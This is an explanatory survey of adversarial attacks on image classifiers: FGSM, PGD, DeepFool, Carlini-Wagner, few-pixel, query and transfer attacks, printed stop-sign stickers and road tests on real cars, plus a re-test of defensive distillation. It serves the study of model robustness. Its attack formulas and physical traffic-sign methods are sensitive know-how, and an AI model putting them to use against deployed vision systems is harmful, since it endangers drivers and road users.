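# Adversarial attacks on convolutional image classifiers, and whether interpretable or feedforward-designed networks resist them better

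## Adversarial examples and the classifiers under comparison

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat", "ship" or the digit 7. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it. The attacker computes the change for the classifier under attack, and on an ordinary photograph it can be too faint for a person to notice.

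Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into a thousand kinds of object, had labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a wrong label of their choosing. In one set, they got AlexNet to label every altered picture "ostrich". The typical change per pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), or less than two of the 256 brightness levels. The search worked on every image they tried, in every network they studied.

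Random noise fools classifiers far less effectively than computed changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still labeled 51% correctly. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

The changes also carried over from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digits into two halves and trained a small, non-convolutional network on each. They then altered test digits just enough to fool the first network every time. The second network got only 5.9% of these wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the same alterations to an average of 0.1 per pixel, the second network's error rose to 43%, while equally large noise left it at 2.7%. An attack can therefore carry over, but it may require a bigger change. The US standards agency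 NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2e2025), describes later work in which a single perturbation fooled several deep image networks on most images.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks", the paper that first reported adversarial examples in these networks, says that networks "learned by backpropagation have nonintuitive characteristics and intrinsic blind spots" and that they are hard to interpret. This suggests that a network might have fewer blind spots if a person can follow its workings, or if its weights come from a procedure other than backpropagation. Later research tests this idea.

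The guess had evidence against it from the start. Szegedy and colleagues also fooled plain linear classifiers, which have one weight per pixel for each digit and are among the most transparent image classifiers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, noted that people often treated the problem as a flaw of deep networks even though linear models share it. According to NIST, attackers had been evading linear spam filters since at least 2004.

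### What a convolutional classifier computes

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue), or 3,072 in all, and the classifier maps them to one score per class.

A convolutional network computes this function in layers. The basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights $a$ by the pixel values $x$ underneath, adds them up and adds a constant $b$:

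$$y = a^T x + b, \qquad z = \max(0, y)$$

The result $y$ is large where the patch of image resembles the pattern in the filter. The ReLU (rectified linear unit), shown on the right, replaces negative results with zero. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small block, typically 2 × 2, so that a pattern can still be detected if it has shifted by a pixel. After a few rounds of these steps, the network applies fully connected layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs.

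LeNet-5 is an early convolutional network for recognising digits. Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) rebuilt it without backpropagation in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design*. Six filters of 5 × 5 pixels turn a 32 × 32 grey image into six maps of 28 × 28. Pooling, sixteen more filters and more pooling reduce these maps to 5 × 5 × 16 = 400 numbers. Fully connected layers reduce the 400 numbers to 120, then 84, then 10, one for each digit. A softmax function converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the digit with the highest probability becomes the label.

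A network's weights are usually learned through backpropagation. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The common choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the correct label. If $p$ is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if $p$ is 0.01, it is 4.6. Backpropagation passes the output error back through the layers to calculate how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. Together, these slopes form the gradient. The training program then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process across the whole training set, often for tens or hundreds of passes.

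The same calculation can continue past the first layer to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which an attacker can use to determine whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on fixed images, whereas an attack changes the image to increase the loss while the weights stay fixed. The attacker's calculation doesn't depend on how the weights were obtained, which gives some reason to doubt that a different training procedure would help.

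Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs, and researchers mostly use a version with 1,000 classes.

### How small is a small change?

Any claim about robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do, since an attacker with no limit could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which requires the altered image $x'$ to satisfy $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the original image and the bars denote a measure of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common measures. The l0 norm counts how many pixels changed. The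 l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value.

If four grey pixels in a strip change by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0, the l0 distance is 2, because two pixels changed. The l2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The l-infinity distance is 0.04.

On CIFAR-10 the standard setting is an l-infinity budget of 8/255, which Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, traces to early work on adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns). Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range. But the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, and if every one changes by the full amount, the l2 distance is about 1.74. A budget therefore has to be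 read together with its norm. An undefended network can fail under a much smaller budget than 8/255. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1/255.

These budgets are a convenience, as most people who use them admit. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) conceded that real attackers do not keep to such limits, but defended the limits because a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones. Failing the test is therefore much stronger evidence of how a model would fare against real attackers than passing it.

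Once a budget is set, a classifier can be given two scores. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, an image would count as robust only if every permitted alteration left the label correct, but there are far too many alterations to check. At 8/255, each pixel value has up to 17 settings, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3072 permitted versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling doesn't help much. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

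Researchers measure robustness by running an attack and counting the images the network still labels correctly. If a network labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then makes it mislabel 400 of those, its clean accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy under that attack is 54%. A better attack might make it mislabel another 200, and its robust accuracy would fall to 34% although the network had not changed. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and only a proof gives a lower bound.

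### What the attacker knows

NIST sorts attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and weights, and can compute input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, and the two main methods are query attacks and transfer attacks. In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the target and uses only its outputs, which are either confidence scores or, in the harder version, just the final label. Recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model, often one trained for the purpose, and then tries them on the target. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights.

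The accepted test gives the attacker white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this with a principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. They add that robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence, because a standard attack with standard settings may fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) still follows the white-box convention. It gives the attacker the architecture, weights, gradients and defence mechanism, and forbids only tampering with the training data, the training procedure or the weights.

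If adversarial examples computed on an ordinary network fail to fool an unusual one, that is a transfer result. It shows that the two networks have different weak points, but not that the unusual one has fewer.

### "Feedforward" and "interpretable"

The term "feedforward-designed" is confusing because almost every convolutional classifier is feedforward when it runs. Numbers pass from the input through the layers to the output, with no loops. This is true even of networks trained by backpropagation, because their backward pass happens only during training.

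Kuo and colleagues compute the weights of a feedforward-designed network in a forward pass, without backpropagation, one layer at a time from the statistics of the data that reach each layer. The filters come from a variant of principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Labels are used only in the fully connected layers, whose weights come from least-squares regression. *From Two-Class Linear Discriminant Analysis to Interpretable Multilayer Perceptron Design* (2020) describes how the group later developed the approach under the name successive subspace learning.

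"Interpretable" has a similar split. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes models that people can understand as built from black boxes that are explained afterwards. Rudin objects to these added explanations partly because one that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. Rudin also objects that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network responds to, can look nearly the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so they don't show how the network uses those parts.

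An explanation added to a finished classifier does not change its predictions, so it cannot by itself raise robust accuracy. Only interpretability by construction could do so, because it changes the model.

Image models designed to be interpretable are mostly of two kinds. A prototype classifier compares parts of the image with typical examples it has learned and classifies the image by how closely they match. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people have named, such as a bird's "wing color" (*Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification*, 2026), and uses those to predict the class. How interpretable these models are is debatable. *MonoQPM* (2026) notes that they often need further post-hoc analysis before anyone understands them thoroughly.

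Kuo and colleagues also call their network interpretable, but they mean that the mathematics behind each weight is clear, not that a person can read its decisions, as in "red wings, therefore cardinal". Prototype and concept models are meant to give readable decisions, but they usually learn their weights by backpropagation. People often hope for both kinds of interpretability together, but a result about one does not settle the other.

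### The question

Does a transparent design, or one that avoids backpropagation, keep more robust accuracy than an ordinary convolutional network when clean accuracy, perturbation budget and attack strength are equal?

Each of the three conditions rules out an easy way to look robust. Clean accuracy has to match because a classifier that gives every image the same label can't be fooled but is useless. Szegedy and colleagues' linear models showed a milder version of this problem. Strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, more than doubled the change an attacker needed, from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but raised the test error from 7.4% to 20%. Budgets have to match because nearly any network survives a small enough change. Attack strength is the hardest condition to meet because some models have misleading gradients, which can make an attack fail even though adversarial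 examples exist nearby. This defect is called gradient masking, and an unusual architecture may have it by accident. In NIST's 2025 assessment, making even an ordinary network resist attack without losing accuracy remained an open problem.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether interpretable or feedforward-designed networks resist attacks better, and they do not carry equal weight. Re-tests of published defences show how far a reported robust accuracy can fall under thorough attack. Benchmarks of adversarially trained networks provide the robust accuracy that any alternative design has to match. Theory and toy models propose causes of adversarial vulnerability, which can make better resistance more or less plausible but do not test it. Side-by-side comparisons of networks built with and without backpropagation come closest to answering the question, provided that the attacks on both are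 equally good. Direct attacks on prototype and concept models test the interpretable designs themselves. Some simple transparent classifiers have certificates, which are proofs that no change within a given radius can alter a particular prediction, however skilled the attacker. Finally, measurements of robustly trained networks examine whether robustness makes a network more interpretable.

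## How attacks on image classifiers are computed

To attack an image classifier, an attacker searches for either the change to the image that raises the classifier's loss the most within a fixed perturbation budget, or the smallest change that flips the label. Most methods use the input gradient to guide the search, but a few don't.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is easiest to derive for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Say that a score $w^\top x$ above zero means "cat". If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the image, the score becomes

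$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

The attacker subtracts ε from each input value with a positive weight and adds ε to each input value with a negative weight. This lowers the score as far as possible without changing any value by more than ε. The change to the input is $\eta = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score falls by $\varepsilon m n$.

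A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If the average weight size is 0.02 and the budget is 8/255, the attack lowers the score by 3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 1.93. Each value contributes only about 0.0006, but every change lowers the score. If the attacker chose each direction at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically shift by √3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.035. An image with a score of 1 would still be classified as a cat after the random change, but the computed change would lower its score to −0.93.

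A deep network isn't linear, but over a short distance its loss is roughly so, and the input gradient then plays the part of the weights. FGSM, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the correct label $y$, and the sign function keeps only the direction (up or down) for each value. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

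For a two-class linear model, no other change within the same l-infinity budget increases the loss more than this step. A linear model that told MNIST 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered digits wrong at a budget of 0.25. A small neural network for all ten digits got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This budget is much larger than 8/255, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Much smaller changes are enough to fool a classifier on photographs. In a well-known demonstration that *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces, a network labeled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labeled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after an FGSM step of 0.007.

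The linear approximation has limits even at these distances. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that moving in the FGSM direction crosses noticeably more of the linear pieces than moving in a random direction.

### Many smaller steps: BIM and PGD

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting image for the whole journey. The obvious repair is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, called this the basic iterative method (BIM):

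$$x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_N, y))\big\}$$

The step size $\alpha$ was one brightness level out of 255, and clipping returns any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 levels, if a pixel that started at 120 has reached 128 and the next gradient step raises it to 129, clipping returns it to 128. The method took 10 steps for a budget of 8.

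Kurakin and colleagues also built a version that aims for the class to which the network gives the lowest probability. ImageNet has many breeds of dog, and they wanted more interesting mistakes than confusing one sled dog with another. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3, a standard convolutional network, even at the smallest budget they tried. Larger budgets reduced accuracy very little further until they began to destroy the picture. The version aimed at the least likely class fooled the network on most images at fairly small budgets.

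Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the form of this attack that became standard. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from the attacker's problem stated in full, with $S$ as the set of permitted changes:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(x + \delta, y)$$

PGD climbs towards that maximum by repeating

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

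where $\Pi$, the projection, returns the nearest permitted image. For an l-infinity budget, projection is the same clipping as in BIM. For an l2 budget, it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. The step changes with the norm as well, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general form, in which each step follows the steepest direction under the norm in use. The practical difference from BIM is the start. PGD begins at a random point inside the budget, and a careful attacker runs it from many such points and keeps the worst result.

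Restarts are a precaution against stopping at a low local maximum of the loss when a higher one is nearby. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at local maxima that were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

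However, attack runs that reach nearly the same loss can produce different labels. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a robust accuracy of 57.4% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. A run of 100 steps without restarts lowered this only to 57.2%. An outside evaluator used 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on a subset of 1,000 test images and got 52.9%. Part of that gap may come from the choice of subset, but a PGD score means little without the number of steps and restarts.

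### The shortest way across the boundary: DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

DeepFool drops the budget and measures how far an image is from the nearest wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear two-class model $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, whose decision boundary is the set of images where $f(x) = 0$. The shortest way there runs at right angles to the boundary and has a closed formula:

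$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

In the earlier example, the image's score is 1 and each of the 3,072 weights has size 0.02. The squared length of $w$ is 3,072 × 0.0004, or about 1.23, so each input value has to change by 0.02/1.23, or about 0.016. That is roughly four brightness levels, half the size of the FGSM change.

A deep network has a curved boundary, so DeepFool works in rounds. It replaces the network near the current image with its linear approximation, jumps to the boundary of that approximation, and checks whether the label has changed. If not, it approximates again from the new point. With more than two classes, each round works out the distance to every rival class,

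$$\frac{|f_k(x) - f_{\text{orig}}(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2},$$

and heads for the nearest. The jumps tend to land exactly on the boundary, so the program finally multiplies the total change by 1.02 to push the image just over it.

DeepFool's changes are tiny, averaging 2.3% of the length of the image vector on one CIFAR-10 network, against 12% for the smallest FGSM step that fooled the network on 90% of images. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool because it uses l2 distance, which FGSM isn't designed to minimize. But it still supports the warning from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that a crude attack overstates the distance to the boundary, and so can lead to wrong conclusions about which classifier is more robust. DeepFool is itself greedy in each round, so it isn't guaranteed to find the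 shortest route. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes a successor, FAB, that adds random restarts among other improvements.

The attack by Carlini and Wagner also looks for a small change, but it turns the task into a single quantity to minimise. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes the l2 version as

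$$\min_{x'}\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z$ stands for the logits (the class scores before the softmax) and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. If "cat" has a logit of 9 and the target "dog" has 6, the margin term is 3. It shrinks as "dog" catches up and reaches zero when the two are level, after which only the distance term is left, and it pulls the image back towards the original. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If it is too small the label never flips, and if it is too large the change is bigger than necessary, so the attacker searches for the value that gives the smallest successful change.

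The attack uses logits because the softmax can flatten out. When a network is almost 100% certain, small changes in the image barely affect the cross-entropy, so its gradient gives the attacker almost no guidance. The same changes still affect the logits. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) credits this use of logits for the attack's success against defensive distillation, an early defence that had stopped other methods.

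Attackers can also require the target class's score to exceed the next highest by a chosen margin, $\kappa$, by replacing the zero in the margin term with $-\kappa$. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) points out that the default, $\kappa = 0$, usually leaves the altered images close to the decision boundary. A larger $\kappa$ produces high-confidence examples, which lie further past the boundary. Carlini and Wagner used such examples to attack networks other than the one they had computed the changes on.

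### Changing only a few pixels

All of these methods spread the change over the whole image. An l0 budget allows only a few pixels to change, but by any amount, so the main task is choosing which ones.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, chose them with a saliency map, a ranking of pixels by their use to the attacker. The program computes how each output $F_j$ would respond to a small increase in each pixel $x_i$. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the target class $t$ and lowers the other classes taken together, and its rank is then

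$$\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left|\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

All other pixels score zero. The attacker alters the highest-scoring pixels, recomputes the map and repeats. Against a LeNet digit classifier, the method made the classifier output the chosen wrong label 97.10% of the time while altering 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784. People still read the digits correctly, though the altered pixels are visible as specks.

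Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack first runs their l2 attack on all pixels. It then freezes the pixels that contributed least and repeats with the rest until the l2 attack fails. It was the first published l0 attack that could make an ImageNet classifier output a label chosen by the attacker.

Few-pixel attacks change only a handful of pixels, sometimes one, and usually don't use gradients. Instead, an evolutionary search maintains a pool of candidate changes, each a list of pixel positions and colours. It combines candidates to make new ones and keeps those that most reduce the probability of the correct label.

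### Attacks without gradients

An attacker may have no gradient because the weights are secret, or may have one that points the wrong way. For unusual networks, the main concern is a misleading gradient. Noise in the gradients can weaken a white-box attack without making the network any safer, so *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms* (Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, 2021) adds a few-pixel attack and the Square attack to its four gradient attacks when comparing backpropagation with other learning rules.

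An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can estimate a gradient by changing each input value slightly and measuring how the scores change. This is slow, because a CIFAR-10 image requires 3,072 queries per step. The Square attack uses random search instead. It starts by adding stripes that move every value up or down by the full ε. It then picks a random square region, shifts the colours there by plus or minus ε, and queries the classifier. It keeps the change if the correct class's score falls relative to the other classes, and otherwise discards it and tries another square. The squares get smaller as the attack proceeds.

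Changing every value by the maximum allowed makes sense for the same reason as in the linear example. Compact squares suit convolutional filters because the filters respond to small neighbourhoods of pixels. Talluri lists Square, FAB and two variants of PGD as the components of AutoAttack, a standard test suite.

Decision-based attacks need only the classifier's final label. HopSkipJump starts from any image that already has a wrong label, such as a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original. A binary search finds the point on the line between the two images where the label changes. The attacker then tries many small random changes around that point and records which ones give a wrong label. The average of the successful directions, minus the average of the failed ones, approximates the direction that leads away from the correct class. The attacker takes a step in that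 direction and repeats the binary search, which produces an altered image closer to the original than the previous one.

The remaining method is a transfer attack, which uses a substitute model, or surrogate. Papernot and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture but can collect images like those it was trained on and train a common network on them. If the attacker has labels from another source, the method needs no queries to the target. It works only if adversarial examples computed on the surrogate also fool the target.

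### Which attacks transfer, and why

A change computed on one model carries over to another to the extent that both models respond to the same directions. In the linear example, suppose a second classifier also gives the image a score of 1 and has weights of size 0.02, but only 80% of its weights have the same sign as the first classifier's. For the other 20%, the attacker's changes raise the second score, so each attack lowers that score by only 60% as much as it lowers the first. The FGSM step lowers the first score by 1.93 and the second by about 1.16, which takes the second from 1 to −0.16 and makes that model wrong too. DeepFool's change lowers the first score by 1.02, just enough to cross the boundary, but it lowers the second by only 0.61, which leaves a score of 0.39 and the correct label.

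An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image barely across the decision boundary, so the image may not fool another network whose boundary lies slightly elsewhere. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiment, near-minimal changes rarely fooled the second network until the researchers enlarged them. The DeepFool paper didn't measure transfer, but its method looks for the smallest change that works, which is the kind that transfers worst. An unusual network will probably correctly label most DeepFool images computed on an ordinary network, whether or not it is robust. FGSM with a generous budget, PGD, and Carlini-Wagner with a high confidence setting are fairer choices for a transfer test.

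*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that separately trained models share directions because they learn similar weights when they learn the same task from similar data. Its experiments with MNIST digits partly support this. In one experiment, twelve networks of the same design, trained from different random seeds, made predictions as a group. Changes computed against a single network raised the group's error to 87.9%, compared with 91.1% for changes computed against all twelve. In another, when a neural network and a plain linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the neural network and a radial basis function network, which responds to how close an image is to stored centres and is much less linear.

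That last figure matters for interpretable and feedforward-designed networks, because a model built on different principles should share fewer directions with an ordinary network and so resist more of its adversarial examples. Transfer attacks are also generally weaker than white-box attacks. The best networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept more than 95% accuracy on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10 under transfer attacks, and 89% and 46% under their strongest white-box attacks.

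### One perturbation for many images

For a linear classifier, the best change is $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which doesn't depend on the image, so the same pattern works on every cat image. Deep networks behave similarly enough that some single patterns, called universal perturbations, work on most images.

To build a universal perturbation, an attacker goes through a collection of images with a pattern $v$, which starts at zero. Whenever $v$ fails to fool the network on the current image, the attacker computes the smallest extra change that would fool it (DeepFool can supply this), adds the change to $v$ and projects the sum back into the perturbation budget. The attacker repeats these passes until $v$ fools the network on a large enough share of the collection. The computation is slow, but afterwards attacking a new image takes only one addition, and the attacker doesn't need to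 know in advance what the image will show.

### Rotations, generated perturbations and patches

Small norm budgets exclude many changes that a person would hardly notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change a pixel's value from 0 to 1 where black meets white, which is about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. Rotations have the same effect. An attacker can exploit shifts and rotations without a gradient, because a grid of 31 angles and 25 shifts has only 775 combinations and a program can try them all.

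Attackers can also use generative models to make perturbations that aren't confined to a norm ball. The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations, using the target's errors as the training signal. Training takes a while, but each new perturbation then needs only one forward pass, and the attacker can add loss terms that make the result look natural. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) applies this method to traffic signs. A segmentation model finds the edge of the sign, where drivers pay less attention than to the symbol, and the generator fills only that strip with a natural-looking texture. The attack worked with white-box access on four sign-recognition networks, and printed versions worked from various distances and angles.

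A patch attack changes only a small area of the image, but the pixels there can take any colour. To make the patch work wherever it appears in the picture, the attacker maximises the average loss over many random positions, sizes, angles and lighting conditions. This averaging, known as expectation over transformation, also makes attacks still work when they are photographed.

### Through a printer and a camera

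Kurakin and colleagues tested whether ordinary adversarial examples still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They printed clean and altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in normal indoor light. They then cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to Inception v3, the network they had used to compute the changes. Each test used 102 randomly chosen images. At a budget of 16/255, the network's accuracy was as follows:

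| Attack | Altered files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of clean prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the ranking of the attacks, so the one that was most effective on the digital files became the least effective, while FGSM remained as effective as before. Iterative methods find finer patterns that depend on exact pixel values, and printing blurs those patterns away. Photographing a print affects an attack much as switching to a slightly different model does, so the result fits the account of transfer between models.

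FGSM was less robust in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), where printing destroyed both FGSM and PGD changes at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, though that test used only six images. Both attacks worked again when the computation accounted for the printer and camera, and in many cases they reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

Road signs are harder, since the camera moves and the attacker can't touch the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers for a stop sign by minimising

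$$\lambda\,\|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, L\big(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta),\, t\big).$$

The mask $M$ restricts the change to sticker-shaped regions. The non-printability score, NPS, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term averages the loss for the target label $t$, "speed limit 45", over many views $x_i$ of the sign. Some of these views are real photographs taken from different distances and angles. $T_i$ tilts and scales the stickers to match each view.

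The attackers stuck the resulting pattern, a set of black and white rectangles that could pass for vandalism, on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the target label from all 15 fixed positions tested, which were 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, it gave the target label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. It made no mistakes on a clean sign. The classifier was small, with three convolutional layers and 17 kinds of sign, and the attackers knew its weights. They cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random crops, the success rate fell to 70%.

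### Tests on real cars

A car's system has to find a sign before it can read it, and in 2019 people doubted whether such stickers mattered for driving. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites work in which altered signs posed no danger to object detectors, the models that locate things in a scene. However, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial car's sign recognition on the road.

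Researchers have since developed many more methods. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, survey experiments in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, causing a classifier to read it as 80, and in which flickering LEDs left stripes in the camera image that people at the scene couldn't see. Other researchers made patches that reflect only in headlights, or posters on the road surface that cause detectors to report objects that aren't there. Most of these experiments targeted research models, and a survey of successful attacks gives little indication of how often such attacks fail.

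In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including a version of the stop-sign stickers. They computed each attack on two surrogate models, then drove four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years past the altered signs at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, and each was run three times. The original papers had reported an average transfer success of 51.6%. On the cars, 28 of the 30 combinations failed in every run, while the other two, both on the stop sign and the same car, worked every time.

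Memory may be part of the reason. Three of the cars stored a sign after detecting it for one second and kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment of the approach. If it has a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time. A fake sign has to work only once, so an attack with a 10% chance at each of those moments succeeds 65% of the time.

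Memory can't fully explain the failed attacks, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that was fooled had it. Poor transfer from the surrogates is at least as likely an explanation, and a white-box attacker wouldn't have that problem. Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' networks, so their 28 failed attacks are better evidence that an unknown system is hard to attack than that its classifier is robust.

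## Re-tests of published defences

An attack can fail because the classifier is robust or because the attack was poor. The best way to tell is a re-test, in which someone other than the inventor studies the defence, builds an attack for it and measures how much accuracy is left. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but if the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Most of the defences that re-testers broke had unusual parts that standard attacks couldn't handle, and many interpretable and feedforward-designed networks have such parts too.

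### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed training two networks in sequence. The first is trained with its logits divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. It then labels the training images with probabilities, such as 80% "7" and 20% "1", and a second network of the same size is trained on these labels at the same temperature. $T$ is set back to 1 when the second network is used. On one network, this defence cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported that the defence also stopped FGSM.

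Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the protection was a side effect of numerical rounding. A network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. If a wrong class's logit is 5 below the right one's on the ordinary network, its probability is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. On the distilled network the gap is 500, and $e^{-500}$ is about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too. Carlini and Wagner found in their longer paper that DeepFool stalled on distilled networks for this reason.

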